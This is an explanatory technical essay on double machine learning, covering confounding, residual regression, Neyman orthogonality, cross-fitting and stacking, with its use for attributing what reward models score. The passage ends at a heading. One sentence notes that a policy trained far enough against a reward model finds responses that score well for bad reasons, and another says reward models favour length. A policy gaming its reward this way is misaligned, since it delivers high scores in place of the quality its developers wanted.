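# Double machine learning under misspecification, and its use for attributing the behaviour of reward models

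## Causal effects, residual regression and reward models

Double machine learning (DML) is a statistical method for estimating how much one variable affects another when other variables, called confounders, influence both. An analyst trains one model to predict the outcome from the confounders and another to predict the supposed cause from them. The analyst then subtracts the predictions from the actual values and measures how the outcome's residuals vary with those of the cause. The method comes from econometrics, where it might be used to estimate the effect of a job-training programme on wages.

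A reward model is a learned function that takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, a single number that stands in for human judgement of the response. Developers of language models use reward models for training, for choosing the best of several sampled responses, and for evaluation. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025) point out in *RATE* that it is often unclear what these black-box functions reward. A high score may come from a correct answer, or from length, layout or tone. Which of these features raised the score is a causal question, and DML is one candidate method for answering it. The reliability of the answer depends on how sensitive the estimate is to misspecification, which means errors in the prediction models or in the assumed relations among the variables.

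### Potential outcomes and confounding

Write D for the treatment, the variable whose effect the analyst wants, with D = 1 for a treated unit and D = 0 for an untreated one. Each unit has two potential outcomes: Y(1), its outcome under treatment, and Y(0), its outcome without. The data never contain both, so the individual effect Y(1) − Y(0) stays out of reach. The usual target is therefore an average over the population, the average treatment effect, which the textbook *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) defines as

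ATE = E[Y(1) − Y(0)].

For a reward model, the unit is a response to a prompt, the outcome is the response's score, and the treatment is some attribute W of the response. Reber and colleagues define the ATE as the expected change in score if W went from absent to present while everything else about the response stayed the same.

Take a made-up reward model with a scoring rule simple enough to write down:

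R = 1·W + 2·Z.

Here W is 1 if the response has a formal tone, and Z is 1 if its spelling is clean. Formal tone is worth 1 point. Suppose an analyst who does not know the rule has 1,000 scored responses, half of them cleanly spelled. Tone and spelling are correlated, perhaps because most of the formal responses came from edited sources: 80% of the clean responses are formal, compared with 20% of the misspelled ones. The 500 formal responses average 2.6 points, since all of them get 1 for tone and 400 get 2 for spelling. The 500 informal responses average 0.4. The raw difference in means is 2.2, more than twice the true effect.

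The surplus of 1.2 comes from spelling (2 points, times a gap of 0.6 in the share of clean responses). Collecting more responses of the same kind would not shrink it. A reward model unaffected by tone, with R = 2·Z, would still show a raw difference of 1.2. Reber and colleagues describe the same problem with sentiment. If the very negative responses in an evaluation set also have more typos and sloppier formatting, a comparison of average scores measures the combined effect of sentiment, typos and formatting.

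Spelling is a confounder here because it affects the outcome and is associated with the treatment. To adjust for it, we compare formal and informal responses within each spelling group. Among clean responses, the formal ones score 3 and the informal ones 2. Among misspelled responses, the scores are 1 and 0. The difference is 1 in both groups, so the average difference is also 1.

That average equals the ATE only under some assumptions. The most important is unconfoundedness, also known as conditional ignorability, which means that treatment is statistically independent of the potential outcomes given the measured confounders X. In the example, formal tone must be as good as randomly assigned among responses with the same spelling. *Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* calls the assumption fundamentally untestable. It concerns potential outcomes that no data set contains, so any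 argument for it has to rely on knowledge of how the data arose.

Overlap requires that treated and untreated units both occur at every value of the confounders. Formally, 0 < P(D = 1 | X) < 1, where P(D = 1 | X) is the propensity. The propensities in the example are 0.8 and 0.2, so overlap holds. If every clean response were formal and every misspelled one informal, neither group would include both formal and informal responses to compare, and no method could separate the effect of tone from that of spelling using those data. This is a concern with real text because the full wording of a response usually determines whether it is formal.

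The notation also relies on two further conditions, no interference and consistency. No interference means that one unit's treatment does not change another unit's outcome. This holds almost automatically for a finished reward model that scores each response separately, but not for training data, because all the training examples jointly shape one model. Consistency means that the observed outcome is the potential outcome for the treatment the unit actually had, which rules out hidden versions of the treatment. For example, "formal" could mean longer sentences to one annotator and no contractions to another, and an average over an unknown mixture of the two is hard to interpret. Reber and colleagues accept that some ambiguity of this kind is unavoidable with attributes such as helpfulness.

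### Regression on residuals

Comparing within groups is easy when the only confounder has two values. But real responses differ in length, topic, layout and vocabulary, and groups matched on all of these soon contain only one response each. Linear regression can adjust for many confounders at once, and the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem shows how.

Suppose an analyst fits the score by least squares on the treatment and the confounders together and reads off the coefficient on the treatment. The theorem states that the same number comes out of a longer route. Regress the treatment on the confounders and keep the residual, the part the confounders fail to predict. Do the same for the outcome. Then regress the outcome residual on the treatment residual. The name for this procedure is partialling out, and for the 1,000 responses it looks like this:

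| Responses | Number | R | R predicted from Z | R residual | W | W predicted from Z | W residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, clean | 400 | 3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Informal, clean | 100 | 2 | 2.8 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | −0.8 |
| Formal, misspelled | 100 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Informal, misspelled | 400 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 | −0.2 |

The two residuals agree in every row, so the slope of one on the other is 1, the true effect. (They agree exactly only because the toy score has no noise.)

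*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that residualising the treatment is crucial, but residualising the outcome is not. In the example, regressing the raw score on the W residual still gives 1, while regressing the R residual on the raw W gives 0.64. The second estimate is too low because the predicted score in the table differs by 2.6 between clean and misspelled responses, although spelling is worth only 2. The other 0.6 is credit for tone, which clean responses have more often, and subtracting the prediction from the score without also residualising W removes that credit.

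The theorem also requires some variation in the treatment to remain after it is regressed on the confounders; otherwise the final regression divides by zero. This condition is the linear counterpart of overlap. *The Frisch–Waugh–Lovell Theorem for Standard Errors* (2020) stresses that the result is pure linear algebra and needs no probabilistic assumption about how the data were generated. The theorem therefore has no causal content, and the coefficient is a causal effect only if unconfoundedness holds and the regression has the right form.

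The right form is a lot to ask. In the example a straight line in Z cannot be wrong, because Z takes two values and a line passes through any two points. If Z were a count of typos, the score might fall steeply for the first few and then level off, and a straight line would leave part of the confounding in place. Robinson (1988), in *Root-N-Consistent Semiparametric Regression*, dealt with this by letting the confounders enter through a function of unknown shape. In the notation now usual, the partially linear model is

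Y = θD + g(X) + U, with E[U | D, X] = 0,

where θ is a constant effect, g is any function of the confounders, and U is noise. Take the expected value of both sides given X, and subtract it:

Y − E[Y | X] = θ(D − E[D | X]) + U.

The unknown g has dropped out, leaving a regression of one residual on another. This matches the linear theorem, except that the predictions can now take any shape that fits the data. Robinson estimated the two conditional expectations with kernel regression, which predicts each value from a weighted average of nearby observations. He described the coefficient as belonging to the "surprise" in the treatment, the part that can't be predicted from the confounders.

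Robinson avoided assuming a shape for g because a wrong assumption generally makes the estimate of θ inconsistent, meaning that it converges to a wrong value as the sample grows. Under regularity conditions, the error of his estimator shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, the same rate as in a correctly specified parametric regression, even though the kernel predictions it relies on converge more slowly.

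*Bayesian Sequential Experimental Design for a Partially Linear Model* (2022) writes out the remaining step from θ to the ATE. Under unconfoundedness, the ATE is the average over X of E[Y | D = 1, X] − E[Y | D = 0, X]. In the partially linear model, g(X) cancels and this difference is θ at every X, so the ATE is also θ.

Double machine learning keeps Robinson's last step but changes the predictors. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Treatment and Structural Parameters* (Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and colleagues, 2016) allows random forests, lasso, neural networks and other learners to estimate nuisance functions, which the analyst needs only to estimate θ. Neyman orthogonality and cross-fitting protect θ from the learners' mistakes. Neyman orthogonality means that small errors in the nuisance functions barely affect the estimating equation, and cross-fitting means predicting each observation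 with models trained on other observations.

### How reward models acquire their scores and what developers do with them

In the classic setup, people compare responses. Each record in a preference dataset contains a prompt q, a response y₁ that the annotator preferred and a response y₂ that the annotator rejected. The Bradley-Terry model turns such choices into scores by assuming

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ | q) = σ(r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂)),

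where r is the score and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts a neural network r, usually a language model with an output layer that returns one number, to minimise the average of −log σ(r(q, y₁) − r(q, y₂)) over the dataset. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences.

In the toy example, two responses to one prompt that differ only in tone have scores 1 apart. If the made-up reward model had been trained this way, the formula would imply a probability of σ(1), or 73%, that an annotator prefers the formal response. Using the raw difference of 2.2 instead would give 90%.

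The loss depends only on score differences between responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for a given prompt leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so training does not determine how scores compare across prompts. The prompt can therefore confound an analysis that pools responses to many prompts. For example, if formal answers are more common on legal questions and the network scores everything about law slightly higher, the analysis would attribute the higher scores to formality.

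According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), the Bradley-Terry model assumes that preferences are transitive, that they depend on a single score for each response, that only the difference between scores matters, and that choices are independent across pairs, with no annotator effects. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail in practice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions annotators who prefer a longer response because it looks more helpful, or who reward confidence in a wrong answer. A reward model trained on such choices learns the same preferences, because giving credit for length lowers the loss whenever length helps to predict the choices. According to *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), reward models often give long responses high scores whether or not the responses are helpful.

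Developers then use the score to train a policy, which is the name reinforcement learning gives to the model that produces the responses. The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A common objective is

maximise E[r(q, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π is the policy, π₀ is the model it started from, KL (the Kullback-Leibler divergence) measures how far the two have drifted apart, and β sets the price of drifting. The penalty is there because r is only a proxy, and a policy that moves far enough will find responses that score well for bad reasons.

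A learned reward model is one of several sources of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) discusses human feedback alongside automatic checks, which are used mainly in mathematics and coding, and rubrics, which break quality into explicit criteria for a language model to judge. Whatever the source, developers choose what to reward and by how much, so the signal that trains a policy can be a sum of terms such as correctness, style and length.

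### Three attribution questions

The question "What is driving this?" can refer to the reward model's scores, the training that produced the reward model, or the final policy. The treatment, outcome and unit differ in each case, as does the difficulty of answering the question by experiment.

*Which attributes of a response raise its score?* The unit is a response and the reward model stays fixed. The spelling example illustrated this question, which also arises for real reward models. In *When Residualization Helps an Audit*, Weon and Kang (2026) gave a public reward model pairs of solutions to the same short programming problem. When the correct solution was terse and the buggy one had comments, the correct one scored higher in 50.7% of cases, which is about chance. When the correct solution had the comments instead, it scored higher in 61.5% of cases. Correctness was determined by running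 tests on the code, so the gap is good evidence that this model's scores respond to the comments themselves.

Weon and Kang's work is the closest to DML on a real reward model because it also applies cross-fitted subtraction. However, they subtract only from the score, and they aim to produce an adjusted score for audits. Nobody appears to have published the full procedure, with both subtractions and a confidence interval for the effect, on the scores of a real reward model.

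*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates a reward model whose inputs are the length of a response and a noisy measure of its quality. A hidden variable drives both quality and length, and people care only about quality. Ordinary regression gives length a weight of about 0.53, although its true effect is zero. To correct this, the paper partials length out of the quality measure and the preference, after which length has a weight of roughly zero. But this procedure estimates a coefficient for quality, and if the predictions are linear, the Frisch-Waugh-Lovell theorem makes it the same coefficient that ordinary regression gives. Length ends up with no weight because the procedure leaves it out of the final score, so the simulation does not test whether DML can measure the effect of length.

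To find which training data caused a reward model's scoring behaviour, we can treat the reward model as the outcome and the presence of a block of preference pairs in its training set as the treatment. The direct way to measure the effect is to retrain the reward model without the block. Developers already make changes of this kind to fix reward models. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) rebalances a reward model's training set so that longer responses do not dominate among the preferred ones, and adds a penalty proportional to length to the loss. Comparing a reward model trained with both changes to one trained with neither would show their joint effect, but not how much of the old length bias came from the unbalanced data.

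When the question is which data, or which term of the reward, made the trained policy behave as it does, the unit of analysis is a whole run of reinforcement learning. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports an experiment of this type, which adds a length-control signal to a reward for quality. Across three sources of reward, the policies' average response length fell by 28.2 to 32.4%, while they kept 99.4 to 102.0% of the quality gains from training on quality alone. Because the researchers set the reward themselves, the shorter responses can safely be attributed to the added signal. It is less certain whether such a result would hold in other settings, since *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a reference book, warns that published results in the field are often noisy and hard to reproduce across settings.

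Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. In the toy reward model, formal tone adds 1 point to the score. But if a policy already wrote every response formally before training, there would be no informal responses for training to discourage, so the reward would not have caused its formality.

### Three kinds of misspecification

DML can go wrong in its learners, in its equation, or in the causal story behind both.

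- A learner may be unable to represent the nuisance function, however much data it has. In the spelling example, a learner that can only predict one constant for all responses subtracts nothing useful, and the residual regression returns the raw 2.2.
- The partially linear form may be false. If formal tone added 2 points to clean responses and nothing to misspelled ones, there would be no constant θ to find, although the estimator would still converge on a number, the slope in the best approximation of that form, as *Cross-Fitting and Fast Remainder Rates for Semiparametric Estimation* (2018) notes.
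- The account of what causes what may be wrong: a confounder may be missing from X, or a variable in X may be a consequence of the treatment.

The last of these can be undetectable in the data. Suppose that formal tone and clean spelling go together instead because writing formally leads an author to correct the spelling. Half the responses are formal, and spelling is clean in 80% of the formal ones and 20% of the rest, so the 1,000 responses are the same as before, row for row. But a developer who asks for formal responses will now get cleaner spelling as well, and the score will rise by 1 point for tone and 1.2 for spelling. The total effect of formality is therefore 2.2, which equals the raw difference, and partialling out spelling removes more than half of it.

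## The case that double machine learning stays valid with flexible learners

Random forests, neural networks and the lasso (a linear regression that sets weak coefficients to zero) all rely on regularisation, which limits how closely a learner fits its data. This makes predictions less erratic but also pulls them away from the true function, and the resulting errors can carry over into the estimate of θ. Chernozhukov and colleagues give conditions under which, despite these errors, the DML estimate is approximately normal around the true θ and its error shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. The usual 95% confidence interval then contains θ in about 95% of large samples, even though the analyst has not specified the shape of g.

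The argument is about estimation only. In *An Introduction to Double/Debiased Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Chernozhukov and colleagues (2025) write that DML is useful only once the analyst has defined the target and understands the assumptions that link it to the data. This section therefore assumes unconfoundedness.

### Why plugging in a learned function fails

The simplest way to use a learner is to let it estimate g, subtract the estimate ĝ from the outcome, and regress what is left on the treatment:

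θ̂ = Σ D(Y − ĝ(X)) / Σ D².

Suppose that ĝ comes from separate data, so that overfitting is not an issue yet. Substituting Y = θD + g(X) + U splits the error into two parts:

√n(θ̂ − θ) = a + b, where

a = (1/√n) Σ DU / mean(D²),

b = (1/√n) Σ D(g(X) − ĝ(X)) / mean(D²).

Multiplying the error by √n expresses it relative to the width of a confidence interval, which narrows in proportion to 1/√n. If the scaled error keeps growing, the true value will eventually fall outside the interval, even if the unscaled error is shrinking.

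Part a is harmless because it averages noise and converges to a normal distribution centred on zero. Part b contains the learner's bias. Given X, the treatment D has mean m(X) = E[D | X], which is generally not zero, so the errors in ĝ do not cancel when multiplied by D. A flexible learner's error typically shrinks like n^(−φ), with φ below 1/2, so part b grows without limit, like n^(1/2 − φ).

In the spelling example, g is 2 for cleanly spelled responses and 0 for misspelled ones. A regularised learner might shrink these values towards their average and return 1.8 and 0.2. Because D is 0 for informal responses, the plug-in estimate averages over the formal ones only. It subtracts 0.2 too little from the scores of the 80% that are cleanly spelled and 0.2 too much from the scores of the 20% that are misspelled. The bias is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.12, so the estimated effect of formal tone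 is 1.12 instead of 1.

### The orthogonal equation

The remedy is a second prediction problem. The analyst also trains a learner m̂ to predict the treatment, computes the residual V̂ = D − m̂(X), and uses it in place of D:

θ̌ = Σ V̂(Y − ĝ(X)) / Σ V̂D.

To see what this changes, write V = D − m(X) for the true treatment residual. Then V̂ = V + (m − m̂), and Y − ĝ = θD + U + (g − ĝ). Multiplying these out gives

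√n(θ̌ − θ) ≈ a\* + b\* + c\*, where

a\* = (1/√n) Σ VU / E[V²],

b\* = (1/√n) Σ (m̂ − m)(ĝ − g) / E[V²],

and c\* collects the leftover terms, such as (1/√n) Σ V(g − ĝ).

Part a\* is again well-behaved noise. Its variance is E[V²U²] / (E[V²])², so the estimate becomes less precise when the confounders predict the treatment well and leave little variation in V. The learners' bias now enters through b\*, where an error in ĝ matters only to the extent that m̂ is also wrong for the same units.

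Return to the spelling example, and let the second learner shrink the propensities from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.75 and 0.25. In both spelling groups the product of the two errors is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01. The average of V̂D is 0.175, so the bias is 0.01/0.175, or about 0.057. That is roughly half the plug-in bias, which may seem a modest return on training a second model. The advantage grows as the learners improve:

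| Error in g | Error in the propensity | Plug-in bias | Orthogonal bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | ±0.05 | 0.12 | 0.057 |
| ±0.1 | ±0.025 | 0.06 | 0.015 |

Halving both errors halves the plug-in bias but cuts the orthogonal bias to about a quarter.

Neyman orthogonality is the general form of this property. The estimator θ̌ is the value of θ at which the sample average of

ψ = (Y − θD − g(X))(D − m(X))

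equals zero, with the learned functions in place of g and m. Now move g by λh(X) and m by λk(X), where h and k are any functions of the confounders and λ sets the size of the mistake. At the true θ, the expected value of ψ becomes

E[(U − λh)(V − λk)] = E[UV] − λE[hV] − λE[kU] + λ²E[hk].

The first three expectations are zero because U has mean zero given D and X, and V has mean zero given X. Only the λ² term remains, so the derivative with respect to λ is zero at λ = 0, which is the definition of Neyman orthogonality. The plug-in equation has D in place of V − λk, so the same mistake changes its expected value by −λE[h(X)m(X)], which is proportional to λ rather than λ².

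Chernozhukov and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulation in which a random forest learns the nuisance functions. The plug-in estimates are well above the true value, and a normal curve that ignores the bias fits them badly. This happens even though the true g is a very smooth function of a few variables, which seems to favour the forest. On the same simulated data sets, the orthogonal estimates are centred approximately on the true value and follow the normal curve.

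*DoubleML* (Bach, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2021) describes a software package and fully specifies a simulation based on the same example. It has 500 observations, 20 correlated covariates and a true effect of 0.5. The treatment depends on the first covariate and on a logistic function of the third, while g is a logistic function of the first plus a quarter of the third. On one simulated data set, the package estimated the effect as 0.515, with a standard error of 0.045. A single run provides little evidence about coverage, but others can easily rerun and modify the design.

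### How accurate the learners have to be

Suppose the error of m̂ shrinks like n^(−φₘ) and the error of ĝ like n^(−φ_g). Then b\* is at most of order √n · n^(−(φₘ + φ_g)), which goes to zero if φₘ + φ_g > 1/2. This condition holds if both learners converge faster than n^(−1/4), which has become the usual rule of thumb. This is a much weaker requirement than the n^(−1/2) rate of a correctly specified parametric model would be.

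The spelling example shows why the learners' errors must shrink strictly faster than n^(−1/4). At exactly that rate, 16 times as much data halves the errors and shrinks the confidence interval to a quarter of its width. The plug-in bias halves, so it doubles relative to the interval. The orthogonal bias falls to about a quarter, so it stays about the same size relative to the interval instead of becoming negligible.

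Because the condition concerns a product, a good learner for one function can make up for a poor one for the other. Chernozhukov and colleagues work this out for the lasso when only a few variables matter, s_g for g and sₘ for the propensity. Ignoring logarithms, DML needs s_g × sₘ to be much smaller than N. Without sample splitting, s_g² + sₘ² must be much smaller than N. With 10,000 observations, 5 variables that matter for the propensity and 500 that matter for the outcome, the product is 2,500 while the sum of squares is 250,025. If the propensity is known, as in a randomised experiment, the outcome learner only needs to converge, however slowly.

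The trade is less generous in the residual-on-residual regression that Robinson introduced. That version subtracts ℓ(X) = E[Y | X] from the outcome instead of g(X). This is convenient, since ℓ is an ordinary prediction target, whereas learning g usually requires a preliminary estimate of θ. But the accuracy condition becomes

‖m̂ − m‖ × (‖m̂ − m‖ + ‖ℓ̂ − ℓ‖) much smaller than N^(−1/2),

where ‖·‖ is the root mean squared error. The error in the treatment prediction now also appears squared, so even perfect outcome predictions cannot compensate for it. Take a treatment learner that ignores spelling and predicts 0.5 for every response. With a perfect ℓ̂, the residual regression gives 0.64, the same figure as when W was left unresidualised. With a perfect ĝ, the estimator θ̌ gives exactly 1.

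Theorists have proved that versions of the lasso, random forests, boosting and neural networks converge fast enough if the function to be learned has some structure, such as sparsity or smoothness. Sceptics of DML mainly object that it is harder to tell whether a particular learner converges fast enough on a particular data set.

### Why the learners need separate data

The remainder c\* contains the term (1/√n) Σ V(g − ĝ). If ĝ is fitted on other observations, each V has mean zero given X and ĝ, so the term has mean zero. Its variance is of the same order as the mean squared error of ĝ, which goes to zero, so the term also goes to zero in probability. This argument fails if ĝ is fitted on the observations in the sum, because each error ĝ(Xᵢ) − g(Xᵢ) can then depend on that observation's own noise and treatment.

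Chernozhukov and colleagues show how bad this can get with a contrived learner. For every observation in its training sample, it returns

ĝ(Xᵢ) = g(Xᵢ) + (Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ)) / N^(1/2 − ε),

that is, the exact truth plus a small fraction of the observation's own deviation from it. Judged by its rate of convergence, this learner is excellent, since its error shrinks almost as fast as that of a correct parametric model. But Yᵢ − g(Xᵢ) equals θDᵢ + Uᵢ, so subtracting ĝ from the outcome also removes a fraction of the treatment effect. The estimate is too low by about θ/N^(1/2 − ε), and after multiplication by √N the bias grows like N^ε.

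Suppose N = 10,000, ε = 0.1, θ = 1, and the residuals U and V are independent with variance 1. The bias is then about −0.025 and the standard error 0.01, so a nominal 95% interval contains the true effect in only about 30% of samples.

The second simulation uses this learner. When the full sample is used both to train the learner and to estimate θ, the distribution of the estimates shifts markedly to the left. Training the learner on one half of the sample, estimating θ on the other half, then swapping the halves and averaging the results removes this bias. The spread stays roughly the same as with the full sample, so splitting loses almost no precision. The learner was designed to show this effect, so the simulation demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how much ordinary learners overfit.

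Older theory dealt with the same remainder by restricting the complexity of the functions that a learner could return. These restrictions, known as Donsker conditions, exclude many modern learners. They fail even for a plain linear model if the number of variables grows with the sample. Cross-fitting replaces them with a procedure that the analyst can simply carry out:

1. Divide the N observations at random into K folds of equal size.
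2. Set one fold aside. On the other K − 1 folds, train one model to predict D from X and another to predict Y from X.
3. Predict the treatment and the outcome for every observation in the held-out fold, and subtract the predictions to obtain the residuals V̂ and Ŷ.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until every fold has been the held-out one.
5. Pool the residuals and compute θ̂ = Σ V̂Ŷ / Σ V̂².
6. Compute the standard error, √(Σ V̂²(Ŷ − θ̂V̂)²) / Σ V̂², and form the interval θ̂ ± 1.96 standard errors.
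7. Repeat everything with new random splits and report the median estimate, with a standard error that includes the variation between splits.

Instead of following step 5, one can estimate θ separately in each fold and average the K results. Chernozhukov and colleagues generally prefer pooling because it is more stable, although Fuhr, Berens and Papies (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects with Double Machine Learning*, could not confirm an advantage in their simulations. The number of folds makes no difference in the limit, but Chernozhukov and colleagues found that four or five folds work better than two in practice, because the learners get more training data.

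Applied work often skips the last step. Fuhr and colleagues found that only 8 of the 36 published applications they examined repeated the random split. They attribute the omission partly to the default setting of a popular statistics program.

Cross-fitting can also make estimates worse in small samples. *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence* (2026) simulates observations that are correlated along two dimensions, as scores would be if several language models answered the same set of prompts. With an effective sample size of 50, two-fold cross-fitting left the learners only 25 to train on. Bias was smaller without cross-fitting for all five learners tested. Cross-fitting usually brought coverage slightly closer to the target, but with much wider intervals. Cross-fitting is most justified when the learners are very flexible and there is enough data to divide.

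### Binary treatments and double robustness

For a binary treatment, DML can drop the constant effect of the partially linear model and let the effect vary freely with the confounders. Let g(d, X) be the expected outcome at treatment level d. The augmented inverse propensity weighted (AIPW) score is

ψ = g(1, X) − g(0, X) + D(Y − g(1, X))/m(X) − (1 − D)(Y − g(0, X))/(1 − m(X)) − θ,

and setting its average to zero gives an estimate of the ATE.

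The first two terms are the effect that the outcome model predicts. The next two correct that prediction using the model's errors. Dividing by the propensity gives more weight to units whose treatment was unusual given their confounders, so that the treated and untreated groups each represent the whole population.

In the spelling example, an outcome model that ignores spelling would predict the raw averages, 2.6 for formal responses and 0.4 for informal ones, giving a confounded effect of 2.2. The correction divides the prediction errors by the true propensities. The 400 formal, clean responses each score 0.4 above their prediction, and dividing by 0.8 gives 0.5. The 100 formal, misspelled responses each score 1.6 below, and dividing by 0.2 gives −8. Averaged over all 1,000 responses, the correction is (400 × 0.5 − 100 × 8)/1,000 = −0.6. The informal responses contribute another −0.6 by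 the same arithmetic, which brings the estimate to 1.

| Outcome model | Propensity model | AIPW estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Predicts 0.5 for every response | 1 |
| Ignores spelling | Correct | 1 |
| Ignores spelling | Predicts 0.5 for every response | 2.2 |

One correct model is enough here, and two wrong ones leave all of the confounding in place. The reason is again a product. For the formal responses, the expected error of the AIPW estimate is

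E[(m(X) − m̂(X))(g(1, X) − ĝ(1, X)) / m̂(X)],

which is zero if either factor is zero throughout. The division by m̂(X) is a warning about overlap, since a propensity close to zero magnifies whatever product remains.

Weighting the outcomes by the propensities without an outcome model also identifies the ATE, but this simpler score is not Neyman orthogonal, and Ahrens and colleagues advise against combining it with generic machine learners.

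"Double robustness" refers to two guarantees, which *Deepening the Understanding of Double Robustness Geometrically* (2024) calls model double robustness and rate double robustness. Model double robustness, the property in the table, means that the estimate converges to the truth if at least one of the two nuisance models is correctly specified. If both models are parametric, the estimate is also asymptotically normal. Rate double robustness means that the estimate is asymptotically normal if both learners' errors shrink and the product of those errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, even if both learners are wrong in every finite sample.

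DML's confidence intervals depend on rate double robustness. Suppose that m̂ stays wrong by a fixed amount while the error of a flexible ĝ shrinks like n^(−0.3). The product of their errors also shrinks like n^(−0.3), so the estimate converges to the truth. But going from 1,000 to 100,000 observations reduces the bias only to a quarter while the interval narrows to a tenth, so the interval ends up excluding the true value. An ordinary DML interval therefore can't be justified by saying that one of the two models is probably correct. *Pulling back the curtain* (2025), a guide for epidemiologists, mentions more complex variance estimators that give correct coverage when only one nuisance function is right.

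### Choosing and combining learners

The theory allows many learners and doesn't specify which to use, but the choice sometimes makes little difference. Chernozhukov and colleagues used five learners and two combinations of them to estimate how eligibility for a 401(k) plan, a US employer-run retirement savings scheme, affects households' net financial assets. With two folds, the AIPW estimates ranged from $6,830 to $7,806, a spread smaller than the standard error of any single estimate (roughly $1,200 to $1,500).

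The agreement is reassuring about the learners, but it doesn't show that their shared answer is right. Learners also don't always agree. The introduction by Ahrens and colleagues revisits a study of pay on an online labour market, where the confounders include the text of the task descriptions. Reasonable learners gave estimates different enough to change the economic conclusion. Reward models also take text as input, so they may have the same problem.

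Fuhr and colleagues compared learners in simulations with a known effect and a continuous treatment, using 100 data sets for each setting. Gradient boosting, which adds up many small decision trees, did well in a broad range of settings. The lasso was biased whenever the confounding was nonlinear and nobody had added transformed variables by hand. Fuhr and colleagues recommend choosing the learner by how accurately it predicts the treatment and the outcome.

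Stacking automates that choice by finding the weighted average of several candidate learners' predictions that is most accurate on observations the learners were not trained on. The weights are usually non-negative and add up to 1. In *Model Averaging and Double Machine Learning*, Ahrens, Hansen and colleagues (2024) tested stacking within DML on simulated data modelled on the 401(k) survey of 9,915 households. They fitted a linear model and a nonlinear gradient-boosting model to the real data and generated artificial households from each. The true effect of eligibility was $6,000. They estimated this effect with each method in 1,000 simulated samples, using two folds for methods that required cross-fitting. The stacks combined ten candidate learners.

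These are selected results for the nonlinear design, with coverage for a nominal 95% interval:

| Method | Mean bias, 9,915 households | Coverage | Mean bias, 99,150 households | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary linear regression | −$2,589 | 58% | −$2,632 | 0% |
| DML with linear regression | −$2,613 | 58% | −$2,635 | 0% |
| DML with lasso, squares and interactions | $704 | 91% | $719 | 60% |
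| DML with a lightly regularised random forest | −$96 | 90% | −$38 | 87% |
| DML with a neural network | −$601 | 93% | −$132 | 93% |
| DML with lightly regularised gradient boosting | $9 | 94% | $31 | 96% |
| DML with short-stacking | $163 | 94% | $34 | 95% |

Orthogonality and cross-fitting did not remove the bias when the learner could not represent the true nuisance functions. DML with linear regression was as biased as ordinary regression, and with ten times the data its intervals never contained the true effect. The lasso's coverage also fell as the sample grew, because the interval narrowed around a value that stayed about $700 too high. Stacking's coverage was close to the nominal 95% at both sample sizes. In the linear design, its coverage was 94% and 95%, compared with 89% and 88% for the lightly regularised forest.

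Stacking adapted its weights to the design. In the smaller samples, linear regression received 69% of the weight for predicting the outcome in the linear design, and the lightly regularised boosting learner received 63% in the nonlinear one. This setup favours stacking, since the candidates always include the learner that matches the truth.

A separate, less tailored simulation in the same paper used nuisance functions that were either a sum of squares and products of covariates or a linear combination of them, with 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations each. The biases of the lasso and of a neural network depended strongly on which function was true, whereas a stack of 13 learners had low bias in both cases. So stacking protects against picking the wrong learner from a varied list, but not if every learner on the list is wrong.

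The short-stacking in the table is a variant of stacking that needs less computation. Conventional stacking runs a further round of cross-validation inside every fold. With five folds, five inner splits and ten candidate learners, it requires more than 250 model fits. Short-stacking requires about 200 fewer because it computes the weights from the predictions that cross-fitting already produces. In one timing with ten folds, it ran around 4.3 times faster, and its estimates were about as good. Ahrens and colleagues recommend it when there are few candidates relative to the number of observations, since many candidates could reintroduce overfitting.

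The number of folds also mattered in small samples. The same researchers drew samples of 200 to 1,600 households from the real survey and compared the estimates with those from all 9,915. At 400 households, the short-stacking estimate differed from the full-sample estimate by an average of $342 with ten folds and $1,078 with two. At 200 households, the differences were $1,355 and $1,842, so the error was considerable even with ten folds.

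## The case that its validity rests on error rates nobody can check

A DML confidence interval has its stated coverage if the two learners' errors, multiplied together, shrink faster than 1/√n. These errors are distances between the learned functions and the true ones, which the analyst doesn't have. The usual substitute is prediction error on held-out data, but this mixes the distance with noise. For the treatment learner m̂,

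E[(D − m̂(X))²] = E[V²] + ‖m̂ − m‖²,

where V = D − m(X) is the part of the treatment that the confounders cannot predict.

In the spelling example the true propensities are 0.8 and 0.2, so the noise variance E[V²] is 0.16. The learner that shrank them to 0.75 and 0.25 has an expected held-out squared error of 0.1625. A perfect learner could have the same error on slightly noisier data, so the figure alone doesn't show that this learner is off by 0.05 everywhere. Comparing two learners on the same responses cancels the noise and shows which is closer to the truth, but not how close either one is.

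Sceptics accept the theorem of Chernozhukov and colleagues but doubt that anyone can know when its conditions hold. In *On the Asymptotic Inadmissibility of Double Machine Learning Estimators Under Structure-Agnostic Models*, Liu, Mukherjee and Robins (2026) point out that the data cannot even rule out errors that never shrink as the sample grows.

### What any method can guarantee

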